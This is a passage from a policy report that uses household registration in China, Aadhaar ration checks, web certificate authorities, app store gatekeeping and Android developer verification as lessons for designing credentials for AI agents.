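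On 22 May 2026 China's government told local authorities to provide schooling, social insurance, rental housing and other services to people where they live, whatever their registration. This could help many of the 250 million people who, China Daily reports, live in urban areas without local registration. BOFIT's *China takes another step in dismantling the household registration system* (2026) calls the guidance a significant step, but notes that it has no timetable and seems to let cities go at their own pace. Nye and Sun are more sceptical because the government committed no new money. Migrants can join more social insurance schemes, but the schemes remain very unequal. In 2022 the average pension was about 3,600 yuan a month for urban employees and 205 yuan in the scheme for other residents. Places at the best universities also still depend heavily on registration. The guidance bars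 cities from using degrees, job titles or tax payments to limit access to services, but Friedman finds nothing in it about home ownership. Several of its promises also apply only to "those who meet the conditions", which local governments largely define.

The reform keeps the register but makes fewer things depend on it, which helps even people who never get a Beijing registration. It has been slow because people who are already registered gain from keeping others out, as the stationers did. Cities pay for most services themselves, and their registered residents worry about losing hospital beds and university places to newcomers.

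### Biometric checks for food rations in India

Aadhaar, India's national identity number, avoids many of these problems at the point of issue. Nearly every resident can get one by giving fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph, and over a billion people have one. People lost access to rations at a different control point, when shops began to require the number.

India sells heavily subsidised grain to poor families through licensed shops, but shopkeepers or officials divert some of it. The state of Jharkhand tried to reduce this "leakage" by giving shops a device that checks a customer's fingerprint against Aadhaar. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the reform using a large randomised trial. According to their 2020 working paper, the trial covered 132 subdistricts, whose beneficiaries were representative of about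 15 million people. The state introduced the checks early in 87 randomly chosen subdistricts, and the other 45 served as a comparison.

The fingerprint requirement didn't reduce leakage by itself. It made collecting rations slightly more troublesome for the average household. Households that hadn't already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card also received about 10% less grain by value. One likely reason leakage didn't fall is that a fingerprint shows that the customer came to the shop, but not that the shopkeeper handed over the full ration. Credentials for AI agents have the same limitation, because they can identify who took part in a transaction but can't show that it was carried out properly.

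In 2017 the state began using data from the devices to calculate how much grain each shop should still have in stock, and it subtracted that amount from the next delivery. Leakage then fell sharply, but families also received less, because shopkeepers who had already sold the missing grain had less to hand out.

In their rejoinder, *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze and his co-authors object that summaries of the study gave the impression of experimental evidence for lower leakage, when there was none. They are right about the randomised part, because leakage fell only after the second reform, which the state hadn't assigned at random. The published study draws on both randomised and "natural" experiments, and Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell, while 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. The evidence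 that the fingerprint rule hurt households without a linked number is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much corruption the wider reform prevented.

Small error rates also add up when people face a check every month. If a check wrongly failed 2% of the time (an invented figure) and each failure were independent, about a fifth of households would miss at least one ration in a year, since 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22. In practice failures aren't independent, because manual labourers and old people often have worn fingerprints. Fewer households would therefore be affected, but the same ones would be turned away repeatedly, which an average error rate doesn't show.

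In 2018, India's Supreme Court limited where Aadhaar could be required. It upheld compulsory use for welfare benefits and income tax, but struck down compulsory linking to bank accounts and mobile phones, and the part of the law that let private companies require the number under a contract. It also said that nobody entitled to a benefit should lose it because a fingerprint check fails. Parliament responded in 2019 by letting banks and phone companies offer Aadhaar as a voluntary option, and new rules in 2025 opened it to more private services. The ruling protected people who could have used another bank or another form of identification, but left the requirement in place for rations. Families have no other shop to go to for rations, and they depend on the shopkeeper to accept other proof when the fingerprint device fails.

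### Where the comparison with agents is weak

Mistaken refusals should do much less harm to agents' users than they did to migrants or hungry families, as long as each refusal applies only to one agent. Sun Zhigang couldn't start again as a new person with a valid permit, but an operator whose agent loses its credential can launch another copy with a new key within seconds and apply again, or switch to a different company's agent.

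Open registration is also harder because agents are so easy to copy. The company register can accept everybody partly because forming a company takes some money and paperwork, and even then fraudsters form companies in bulk. One person with a script could apply for a million agent credentials in an afternoon. If the issuer accepted them all, a shop would learn almost nothing from a listing, and a banned spammer would be back within a minute. Issuers therefore have a good reason to tie each agent to something scarce, such as a deposit, a company or a verified human being. The same reason will affect the agent registers of governments that want someone to hold responsible.

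The history of registering people becomes relevant again when an agent's credential depends on its operator's identity. An issuer that bars the repairer by name stops every agent the repairer runs and any replacement. A repairer whose papers don't match the issuer's database is in a similar position to a household without a linked Aadhaar number, although the repairer can still buy the pumps without an agent.

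Software could also enforce a register more strictly than any of these authorities did, because a shop can use it to check every agent on every order. One historian whom Deazley cites estimates that only 60 to 70% of books printed in London between 1576 and 1640 were regularly entered in the Stationers' register. Thousands of others went on sale anyway, because nobody could check every book in every shop.

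## Web certificate authorities and the browsers that decide whom to trust

Web browsers already check a credential on nearly every page they open, far more thoroughly than anyone checked the Stationers' register. When the repairer visits the parts shop's website, the browser looks for a certificate, a signed statement that ties the shop's web address to its public key. If the certificate is missing or invalid, the browser shows a warning, and many apps fail to connect. Companies and non-profits called certificate authorities sign these statements. The roles from the pump order are reversed here, because the shop needs the credential and the visitor's software requires it.

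### How a website gets a certificate and a browser checks it

The shop's server generates a key pair and sends the public key to a certificate authority, which tests whether the shop controls the web address. In the most common test, according to Let's Encrypt's *Challenge Types*, the authority sends a random string, which the server must publish in a file at a set location on the site, along with a fingerprint of the shop's account key. The authority fetches the file and, if the contents are right, signs a certificate. An attacker who diverts internet traffic might pass a test that relies on a single fetch, so Let's Encrypt fetches the file from several parts of the world. It planned to go from five fetches to seven in November, according to Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026).

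When a visitor arrives, the server sends the certificate and proves it holds the private key. The browser checks that the certificate matches the site's address and hasn't expired. It must also decide whether to accept the authority's signature. An authority uses its most important key, the root key, to certify an intermediate key, which it then uses to sign websites' certificates. The browser follows this chain back to the root key and looks for that key on a built-in list, the root store.

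Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla keep the lists of trusted authorities that most web users depend on, which gives them more power than any authority has. A website refused by one authority can ask another, but if Google removes an authority from Chrome's list, all of that authority's customers must find a new one or lose their Chrome users. A website can't easily keep a separate certificate for Chrome because, as *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) points out, a server sends its certificate before it knows which browser is asking. One certificate therefore has to satisfy every major browser, which gives each browser maker something close to a veto.

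### Three authorities that lost the browsers' trust

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government, and issued 531 fraudulent certificates. One covered web addresses ending in google.com, so anyone who held its key and could redirect traffic could pose as Gmail. iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* reports that about 300,000 IP addresses, almost all in Iran, requested google.com using this certificate.

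DigiNotar noticed forged certificates on 19 July and revoked 332 of them that month, according to the *Interim Report* by the security firm Fox-IT. It didn't immediately tell its customers or the government, and the eavesdropping went on for almost two months, according to *Operation Black Tulip* by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The attack came to light in late August, when a user in Iran got a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in record of Google's real keys. Microsoft, Google and Mozilla stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

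DigiNotar was small, but it could issue certificates for Google's sites because any authority in a root store can do so for any web address. This means an attacker only has to break into the weakest authority.

Symantec was too big a certificate authority for browsers to drop at once. In September 2015 one of its brands issued a test certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Symantec first admitted to 23 unauthorised test certificates, then found another 164 for existing addresses and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. In March 2017 Google said an inquiry into 127 certificates had grown to cover at least 30,000, a figure Symantec called exaggerated. Google removed Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates in stages, finishing in October 2018. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert.

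Browsers stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust even though the company hadn't suffered a break-in. In June 2024 Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop accepting them, and the cut-off was eventually set for 12 November. Apple and Mozilla also set cut-off dates in November. Keyfactor's *Google's Distrust in Entrust* quotes the reasons as a pattern of "compliance failures, unmet improvement commitments" and a lack of measurable progress. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), called the decision disappointing but wrote that the company understood what had led to it. Older certificates kept working until they expired, so Entrust's customers had time to switch. In early 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to another authority, Sectigo.

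Google runs its own certificate authority, so in both of these later cases it acted against a competitor. Competition doesn't seem to have been the motive, since the failures were well documented and other browser makers also withdrew their trust. But no independent body has to approve such a decision before it takes effect, and an authority would have had the same trouble contesting it even if the evidence of its failures had been weaker.

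### What public logs made visible

Google discovered the 2015 certificate for google.com in a certificate transparency log, a public record of certificates that anyone can search. Chrome has required such logging for all new certificates since 2018. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits it to several logs, and each log returns a signed, timestamped receipt. Chrome rejects a certificate that comes without enough receipts.

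A log's operator can't secretly rewrite the record. The operator's software computes a fingerprint of each entry, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until one number is left, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. Changing any old entry changes the final number, so anyone who kept an earlier copy of that number can detect the change.

If Chrome had required receipts in 2011, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to publish the forged Google certificate to use it, and Google could have found it within hours or days. The receipts also made it practical to remove Entrust gradually. Chrome used them to tell old certificates from new ones, because an authority can put a false date on a certificate but can't backdate a log's receipt.

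The logs are less useful for detecting exclusion. They show who received a certificate, but not which applications an authority refused. Authorities publish revocations separately, and the model of accountability in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* doesn't cover revocation either. The paper also finds that website owners have no incentive to use logs outside Chrome's approved list, which includes Google's own logs. Most web addresses are public anyway, but a log of agents' credentials would also show strangers who runs an agent, which many people wouldn't want.

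### Let's Encrypt and its objective test

Before Let's Encrypt, a website owner usually had to pay for a certificate and install it by hand, and many small sites did without. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began issuing free certificates through software in September 2015. Browsers didn't yet have its root key on their lists of trusted keys, so it needed an established authority, IdenTrust, to certify its intermediate key before browsers would accept its certificates.

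*A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt now serves more than 700 million websites and issues ten million certificates on some days. When it began, browsers loaded 39% of pages over encrypted connections, and the share is now over 95% in many parts of the world. Aas doesn't claim all the credit for this increase, and browser makers also encouraged websites to use encryption by marking unencrypted pages as "not secure". According to one count in the *2024 ISRG Annual Report*, 59.1% of all websites used Let's Encrypt. In June 2026, its share was about 74% in a sample of about 165,000 Russian .ru domains, according to IPinfo's *GlobalSign is Revoking SSL Certificates for Russian Websites* (2026).

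Let's Encrypt belongs to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a US non-profit. ISRG's *Annual Reports* page describes the group as funded entirely by charitable contributions. ISRG (2025) reports that tens of thousands of people have donated since 2015. Companies also sponsor it, and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency recently gave €1 million. Because ISRG has many funders, no single one can easily dictate whom it serves, although the contributions are voluntary and could stop.

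The test is cheap because it checks only whether the applicant controls the address. Nobody at Let's Encrypt looks at the applicant's papers, business or politics. Like the company registrar of 1844, Let's Encrypt accepts anyone who meets the formal requirements. Phishing sites can pass the test too. The certificate gives visitors an encrypted connection to the address shown in the browser, but it doesn't show that the site is honest. Browsers use separate lists to warn people about dangerous sites.

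Chan and colleagues suggest Let's Encrypt as a model for agents, which have no comparable issuer. This therefore solves only part of the problem. Software could easily test whether the repairer's agent controls a key or a web address. But an issuer that also had to vouch for the agent's behaviour would need judgement, and applicants would again depend on its discretion.

Let's Encrypt (2026) also reserves the right in its subscriber agreement to refuse a certificate request "in its sole discretion", for any lawful reason "stated or not stated". It may revoke a certificate without notice for reasons ranging from a stolen key to a violation of any applicable law. It may also refuse service to anyone it believes US sanctions cover. An earlier version, from June 2026, required applicants to confirm that sanctions didn't apply to them, in broad wording that alarmed users. Let's Encrypt apologised,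 replaced the clause in July and said its practice hadn't changed. It still serves non-governmental users in several heavily sanctioned countries, under US exemptions for internet communication.

People who are refused a certificate have little recourse. In the Let's Encrypt forum thread *Try to debug certificate issue for max.ru* (2026), someone asked about a certificate refused for max.ru, the address of a Russian messaging service. A volunteer who replied didn't know whether there was any appeals process.

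The success of Let's Encrypt has also made much of the web depend on one organisation. If it failed, other authorities would suddenly have to issue millions of extra certificates a day. The procedure it uses, ACME, is an open standard that other authorities support, so after an ordinary failure many website owners could switch to another authority by changing a few settings. A website owner would find it much harder to get a replacement if a government had ordered all the authorities to refuse that owner.

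### Shorter certificates and quicker exclusion

Certificate authorities and browser makers vote on common rules in an industry body called the CA/Browser Forum. The forum's *Ballot SC22* (2019) proposed shortening certificates' maximum lifetime, arguing in part that authorities could then correct mistakes sooner. The authorities did not agree. *Certificate lifetimes to shrink to just forty seven days* (Ristić, 2025) recounts that Apple imposed a 398-day limit anyway in 2020, and the authorities had to comply.

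The next reduction in certificate lifetimes met little resistance. In April 2025, 25 of the 30 authorities that voted supported a schedule that ends at 47 days (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*). The maximum has been 200 days since March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029 (Hicks, *47 day certificates*). Let's Encrypt, whose certificates now last 90 days, will make 64 days its default in February 2027 and also offer certificates that last 45 or 6 days.

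Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen key, but they also let a certificate authority cut off a website faster by refusing to renew its certificate. Suppose a website owner always tries to renew when a third of the certificate's lifetime remains. If the authority refuses, an owner with a 398-day certificate has about 133 days to find another authority. That falls to about 16 days with a 47-day certificate and 2 days with a 6-day certificate. The authority doesn't have to revoke anything, and its decision may leave no public trace.

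Revocation has always been unreliable on the web because many browsers don't check every certificate's status with the authority. In 2025, Let's Encrypt shut down its service for answering these checks, partly because they can reveal which sites people visit.

Short certificate lifetimes push site owners to automate renewal, which makes it easier to change authorities. Two days is plenty of time to switch if another authority will accept the site, but Russian organisations have not always found one that will.

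### Sanctions against Russian websites

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Fedorov (2022), wrote to ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. He asked it to revoke Russia's .ru, .рф and .su domains, help get their certificates revoked and shut down root servers in Russia (Digital Watch, *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space*). Revoking the domains would have affected every Russian website that used them, including independent news sites.

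ICANN refused within days. Its chief executive replied that it had "no sanction-levying authority" and that its job was to keep the internet working, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off*. The Congressional Research Service's *A Revisit of the Domain Name System After Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022) adds that independent operators maintain the root servers, so ICANN couldn't have switched them off on its own. ICANN's narrow mission helped it to refuse. But Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN, which is based in California, so the episode doesn't show that ICANN could resist an order from the United States.

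Certificate authorities are businesses that have to follow sanctions law. *Where .ru?* (Jonker, Akiwate and colleagues, 2022) notes that private firms also restricted their business in Russia or left the country independently of government action. Sanctioned Russian banks lost foreign certificates or couldn't renew them. In March 2022 Russia set up a national certificate authority to issue replacements, but only the Russian browsers Yandex and Atom accepted its certificates (Digital Watch, *Russia creates its own TLS certificate authority to bypass sanctions*). According to Candid.Technology, Russian media circulated a list of 198 domains whose owners had been told to use the new certificates, and Sberbank, VTB and the central bank had already switched.

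Most website owners stayed with foreign authorities. In June 2026 IPinfo found only 17 sites in its sample that used the state authority. That month GlobalSign, which is registered in Belgium and has a Japanese parent company, began revoking Russian organisations' certificates in large numbers. *HTTPS с геополитическим привкусом. Российским сайтам снова показывают красную карточку* (Antipov, 2026) reports that nine foreign authorities revoked 7,136 certificates at 620 Russian organisations between 5 June and 15 September. GlobalSign revoked 4,787 of them. On 18 June alone, 1,432 certificates stopped being valid. Some of the organisations affected weren't on any sanctions list.

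ServerNews' *Удостоверяющий центр GlobalSign начал отзыв EV-сертификатов у российских компаний, находящихся под санкциями* (2026) reports two conflicting explanations for the timing. GlobalSign's Russian office pointed to a CA/Browser Forum rule from May 2026 that made checks against sanctions lists compulsory for certificates that confirm a company's identity. The Russian technology site OpenNet replied that the requirement dates from 2022, and suggested that lawyers or regulators had changed their view of an exemption for internet security services. If OpenNet is right, hundreds of organisations lost their certificates without any new rule being introduced.

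Some of GlobalSign's customers moved to Harica, a Greek authority, which then revoked 614 certificates itself. Others moved to TrustAsia, a Chinese authority, which revoked 538. Competition between authorities protects website owners from one authority's arbitrary decisions, but much less so when the authorities follow the same sanctions rules or need the same browsers to trust them.

By August seven major Russian banks were using certificates from the state authority, according to TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers*. Their customers have to use a Russian browser or install the state's root key themselves. This gets around the exclusion inside Russia, but it could also let the state read those customers' encrypted traffic, because whoever controls a root key that a device trusts can forge certificates for any website. Sanctions meant to punish Russian institutions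 may make it easier for the government to spy on ordinary Russians.

Let's Encrypt matters more in Russia than GlobalSign, which had 13.4% of the .ru domains in IPinfo's sample. If the United States extended its sanctions to all Russian organisations without an exemption, Let's Encrypt would have to refuse them, and nearly three quarters of the sites in that sample would need another authority within 90 days. That would make Let's Encrypt a chokepoint, as SWIFT was for Iran's banks.

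### The dispute over Article 45

The European Union tried to take some of this power away from browser makers. Article 45 of its proposed revision of eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identification, required browsers to recognise "qualified website authentication certificates". Providers approved by EU governments issue these certificates to confirm which person or company is behind a website. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) describes an intense controversy that set browser makers and security researchers against government agencies and the approved providers.

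Supporters argued that Europeans should be able to see who runs a website, and that publicly supervised providers shouldn't need permission from a few mostly American companies. Browsers show the same icon whether an authority has checked a company's legal existence or only its control of an address. Some supporters accused Mozilla of defending a monopoly in which browser makers set their own rules outside any regulatory system.

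Mozilla objected that governments could intercept encrypted traffic across the EU through authorities they had picked, and that browsers couldn't stop trusting an authority without its government's consent. Biometric Update's *Hold up 300 say eIDAS rules could make surveillance easier* reports that more than 300 experts signed an open letter against the proposal. A separate letter from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that security specialists would be unable to respond quickly to dangerous certificates. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) quotes that letter's complaint that the law treated government-appointed authorities as if they "can pose no cybersecurity risk". This objection is hard to dismiss because the Dutch government had also relied on DigiNotar.

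The regulation that took effect in May 2024 was a compromise. Browsers must recognise the qualified certificates and display the identity information in them. But the preamble leaves browser makers free to choose how they authenticate web addresses and encrypt traffic. A browser can therefore show a company's name from a qualified certificate and still require an ordinary certificate from an issuer on its own list for the connection. A browser maker with well-founded security concerns may also take precautionary measures against a qualified certificate. It must report them to regulators, who can investigate and ask it to stop.

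Both sides had a good argument. Browser makers had stopped careless authorities, public logs had exposed bad certificates, and automatic issuance had let small websites get certificates for free. But these did little to limit the browser makers' power. Rivalry between browser makers helps when one is slow to act on a bad authority, but it doesn't much help an authority that only Chrome rejects, because few website owners are willing to lose Chrome's users.

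Forcing browser makers to admit more authorities is also difficult, because each new one can vouch for any web address. The designers of a system for agents could avoid this problem by limiting what each issuer may vouch for. If a Dutch issuer could sign only for agents of Dutch companies, a shop could accept it without the risk that someone who broke into the issuer could impersonate an Indian company's agent. Admitting a bad issuer by mistake would then do less harm, so whoever keeps the list of trusted issuers would have less reason to turn new ones away.

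## App stores, developer registration and device attestation

An iPhone won't run an app without a valid signature, even if its owner wants to run it, whereas a browser usually lets a visitor click past a certificate warning. Apple and Google, whose systems run almost every smartphone, also take a share of what many apps earn, so the company deciding whether to approve an app often has a financial interest in the decision.

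### How Apple and Google admit and remove software

A developer who wants to sell an iPhone app pays Apple $99 a year for an account, accepts its licence agreement and generates a key pair. Apple signs a certificate for the public key. The developer then signs the app and uploads it. Apple's reviewers check it against the company's guidelines, which cover malware but also pornography, payments and much else. If they approve it, Apple adds its own signature. The iPhone's operating system checks signatures before running any code, using an Apple key built into the device, and the owner can't add another company's key.

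Apple can punish a developer with varying severity. If it removes an app from the store, new downloads stop but installed copies keep working. If it closes the developer's account, updates stop too, and the app slowly breaks as the operating system changes. If it revokes a signing certificate, installed copies may no longer open. Apple did this to Facebook in January 2019, after Facebook used a certificate meant for employees' apps to give the public an app that collected their data. Facebook's internal apps, including those for company transport and lunch menus, would not open until Apple restored the certificate about a day later.

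Android developers sign apps with keys they generate themselves, and the phone checks only that an update carries the same signature as the version it replaces. Google's Play Store has accounts, reviews and commissions much like Apple's, but users can also install apps from a website or another store (sideloading). Google can disable a harmful app through its malware scanner, Play Protect, but until 2026 developers who stayed out of the Play Store didn't have to tell Google who they were.

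### Epic v. Apple

In August 2020 Epic Games added its own payment option to the iPhone version of its game Fortnite to avoid Apple's 30% commission. Apple removed the game the same day and closed Epic's developer account two weeks later. It also planned to cut off the accounts Epic used to maintain Unreal Engine, software that many other companies use to build their games. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers blocked that plan, which would have hurt developers who had nothing to do with the dispute. She let Apple keep Fortnite off the store because Epic had broken its contract on purpose.

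Apple won most of the case in 2021. According to the think tank AEI, the court found no violation of federal law but held that Apple broke California law by preventing developers from telling customers about other ways to pay. It ordered Apple to allow buttons and links to outside payment pages. It also ruled that Apple had the right to close Epic's account.

Apple then allowed the links and charged 12% to 27% on purchases made through them. On a $10 purchase inside an app, Apple's usual 30% commission costs the developer $3. Through a link, a large developer would have paid Apple $2.70 and a card processor perhaps another 30 cents, so the link would have saved the developer nothing. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and banned any commission on these purchases. Fortnite returned to the US store the next month, after almost five years.

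An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but told the judge to reconsider what Apple could charge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025). The law firm Perkins Coie says the court considered a total ban on charging punitive, but would let Apple recover only the costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for coordinating the links. Apple has proposed charging 15%, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*.

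On 30 June 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to review only the contempt finding in the case (Mealey's *High Court Limits Review In Epic, Apple Antitrust Row* (2026)). Apple (2026) argues that the original order didn't mention commissions, and that a court can't hold a company in contempt for violating an order's "spirit". Thirty-two states, Washington D.C., Spotify and Microsoft back Epic (Levytam's *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (2026)). The court will hear arguments on 11 January 2027 (AppleInsider's *Epic wants Apple punished for following letter but not spirit* (2026)). For now, Apple charges no fee on purchases through US links, but this could change in 2027 (Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026)).

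Epic could afford six years of lawyers and the loss of its iPhone customers, but few other developers could. Even in Epic's case, the courts have mainly limited what Apple may charge. Apple still writes the terms for developers and can close the account of any developer who breaks them.

### What the Digital Markets Act changed

The European Union went further with its Digital Markets Act, which has applied to Apple and other large "gatekeepers" since March 2024. Apple must let iPhone users install other app stores and let developers direct customers, free of charge, to offers outside its own store. It may still take security measures against outside apps, but only strictly necessary and proportionate ones.

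Apple complied but put conditions on the new routes. Every app still needs "notarisation", a check and signature by Apple, even if another store distributes it. Developers who wanted to use another store had to accept new terms, including a Core Technology Fee of €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million. A large developer with three million EU installations a year would have owed €1 million, however little the app earned.

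Developers also still needed an account with Apple. In March 2024 Apple closed the account that Epic's Swedish subsidiary planned to use to open a rival store, calling Epic untrustworthy and citing its chief executive's public criticism of Apple's new terms. Apple restored the account two days later, after the European Commission, which could impose large fines, started asking questions. Epic had needed years to get the same result in the American courts.

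In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could direct customers to offers outside its App Store. Apple appealed, and in June it announced new fees that could total as much as 20% of a sale made through a link. The software company MacPaw closed its alternative iPhone store in February 2026, blaming complex terms that kept changing. By August the dispute over app sales appeared to be over, according to *Apple's long-running app store battle with the EU* (Lovejoy, 2026).

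Browser makers have gained less. Apple has long required every iPhone browser to use Apple's engine, the part that turns a page's code into what the user sees. The Act gives competitors the right to use their own engines, but *A competitive web. A stronger Europe*, a campaign letter from Open Web Advocacy in late 2026, says that no browser maker has managed to move its EU users to its own engine. The campaigners blame technical and legal barriers that Apple created.

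Notarisation also lets Apple block apps in its competitors' stores. In 2025 it withdrew notarisation from iTorrent, a file-sharing app on the alternative store AltStore PAL, which then had no way to keep offering it. Apple said that sanctions rules required the withdrawal.

### An app removed at a government's request

People used ICEBlock, a free iPhone app, to report nearby sightings of US immigration officers. It had more than a million users on 2 October 2025, when the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, demanded that Apple remove it, and Apple did so that day. Apple said it acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks, and told the developer, Joshua Aaron, that people could use the app to harm officers. The previous week a gunman had fired on an immigration office in Dallas, and officials said he had looked for apps of this kind. Aaron replied that the app was protected speech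 and compared it to map apps that show speed traps.

ICEBlock had never been on Google Play. Google removed similar apps at about the same time, but said that they broke its policies and that the Justice Department hadn't asked it to remove them.

No judge had to assess whether the safety concern was valid before Apple removed the app. Apple's guidelines already gave it enough discretion to act on a request, so the government didn't need to use any legal power. Aaron later sued the officials. Android users could still get this kind of app from its developer's website, and the developer didn't have to give Google a name.

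### Google's register of Android developers

Google announced the end of that anonymity in August 2025. *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) set out a rule that certified devices, meaning those that ship with Google's services, would install only apps registered by a verified developer, wherever the user got them. *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (The Hacker News, 2026) cites F-Droid's count that certified devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China. Verification would open to all developers in March 2026. The rule would take effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand that September, and spread worldwide from 2027.

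According to the campaign Keep Android Open, developers who register must pay Google a fee, accept its terms, supply government identification, prove that they hold their signing key and list their apps' identifiers. Frey likens this to an airport identity check, which is separate from the bag search. Google wouldn't review what the app does, but a criminal whose malware it had taken down couldn't simply come back with a new app under a new name. Brazil's banking federation and government ministries in Indonesia and Thailand welcomed the plan.

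Frey's main figure is Google's finding of over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" than on Google Play. By March 2026, Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) put the ratio at over 90. Both figures come from Google's own analysis, and neither shows how often people install malware or how much of it registration would prevent. If one in 100,000 Play installations were malicious (an invented figure), 90 times that rate would be about one in 1,100. BGR's *Google Will Make Installing Third-Party Android Apps Safer* points out that malware keeps reaching the Play Store, where Google already verifies developers.

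Google also has a tool that doesn't depend on knowing who the developer is. It blocks an installation if the app comes from a source such as a browser or messaging app and requests sensitive permissions. Google says it blocked 266 million risky attempts this way in 2025, which suggests that the threat is large and that Google can stop much of it without a register of developers. Registration could still help against repeat offenders, provided they can't easily borrow or buy other people's identity documents.

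F-Droid, a non-profit store for free and open-source Android apps, objected most loudly. It distributes the work of thousands of developers and can't make them register with Google (Neowin, *Google's shocking developer decree struggles to justify the urgent threat to F-Droid*). It also didn't want to register their apps itself, because it would then take over the apps' identifiers and with them the exclusive right to distribute those apps. F-Droid warned of a "choke point" (Ticong, 2025, *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree*) and predicted that the rule "will end the F-Droid project" (quoted in OSNews).

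The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Free Software Foundation and the Tor Project signed an open letter asking Google to drop the requirement, according to CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google’s planned mandatory developer registration for Android*. Software Freedom Conservancy, which also signed, objected in *SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open* (2026) that collecting legal names endangers developers. For example, an official who wanted to find the developer of an Android app like Aaron's could ask Google for the name.

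Google made several concessions:

- Students and hobbyists can get a free account without government identification. Google first let them share apps with up to 20 devices, and later with 50.
- Users can install unregistered apps through an "advanced flow". They switch on an option in the developer settings, authenticate, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. They can then allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely, as Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, describes.
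- Anyone can still install an unregistered app with ADB, a developer tool usually run from a computer, without the wait.
- In June 2026 Google (2026) limited the September deadline to participating stores.

The 24-hour wait is a clever safeguard against scammers, who often keep a victim on the phone and talk them through installing an app. Few could keep up the pressure until the next day, and a determined user has to go through the wait only once. But it also makes it much harder for independent developers to persuade new users to install an app, since those users have to change their phone's settings and then wait a day. Of the Android Authority readers who answered a poll, 82% called the wait overkill or said it made Android less open, though readers of an enthusiast site are hardly typical phone owners. The hobbyist account also allows only 50 devices, too few for the repairer to share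 a parts-ordering agent with 60 colleagues.

The rule took effect in the four countries on 30 September 2026. It will apply worldwide from January 2027, starting with seven stores, including Google Play and Samsung's and Xiaomi's stores, and will extend to every source of apps over the following months (*Android developer verification will reach every install source*, Pogorelec, 2026). F-Droid is still operating and was preparing its biggest update in a decade in September 2026, according to *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026). F-Droid's prediction hasn't been properly tested yet, because the rule won't reach its apps until 2027.

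Pogorelec reports that registered apps already make up over 99% of Android installations. Many of their developers didn't have to choose to register, since Google had already verified them for the Play Store and registered eligible apps automatically. If refusing everyone without a credential is worthwhile once f > (1 − c)m, then with c = 0.99 and m = 50, the abuse avoided only has to be worth more than 0.5. A company that has already verified most people can therefore make a credential compulsory almost at once, without the slow stage of winning users for a voluntary one.

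### Play Integrity and uncertified operating systems

A developer register records who is responsible for an app. Device attestation gives evidence about the phone on which the app is running. Banks, among others, use it through Google's Play Integrity service, which works roughly like this:

1. The bank's app asks Google's software on the phone for a verdict, and includes a value tied to the current request so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
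2. A security chip in the phone signs a statement about how the phone started up: whether its startup software was locked against changes, which operating system it loaded and how recent the security updates are. A chain of certificates links the chip's key to Google.
3. Google's servers evaluate this and other evidence. They return a protected verdict on whether the app is the version from Google Play, whether the user got it there, and how far Google trusts the device.
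4. The bank's server reads the verdict and decides whether to let the customer in.

The bank learns that it probably isn't dealing with a tampered copy of its app, or with a fraudster running a thousand simulated phones on one computer. This gives the bank protection that a password can't.

The bank also relies on Google to decide which operating systems are acceptable. GrapheneOS is an independent version of Android with stronger security features. The chip in a Google Pixel phone can attest that the phone runs an unmodified copy of GrapheneOS, and the system's developers publish the keys a bank would need to check this. But Play Integrity gives these phones only the lowest of its three device verdicts, because Google hasn't certified the system. Certified phones must include a set of Google's apps, which GrapheneOS leaves out by design. A certified phone that hasn't had a security update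 for years can still get the middle verdict. Google requires a recent update for the highest verdict, but many apps accept a lower one.

A bank could check GrapheneOS's keys itself, and a few app makers do. Most don't, because each would have to do the work separately for a small number of customers.

### Web Environment Integrity

In 2023 four Google engineers proposed something similar for websites, called Web Environment Integrity. A web page would request a token from the browser. The browser would pass the request to an "attester", such as Google Play on an Android phone, which would sign a verdict on the device and the software making the request. The website would check the signature, and its operator could decide how to treat the visitor. The engineers hoped this would help websites detect fake ad views, mass-produced accounts and cheating in games.

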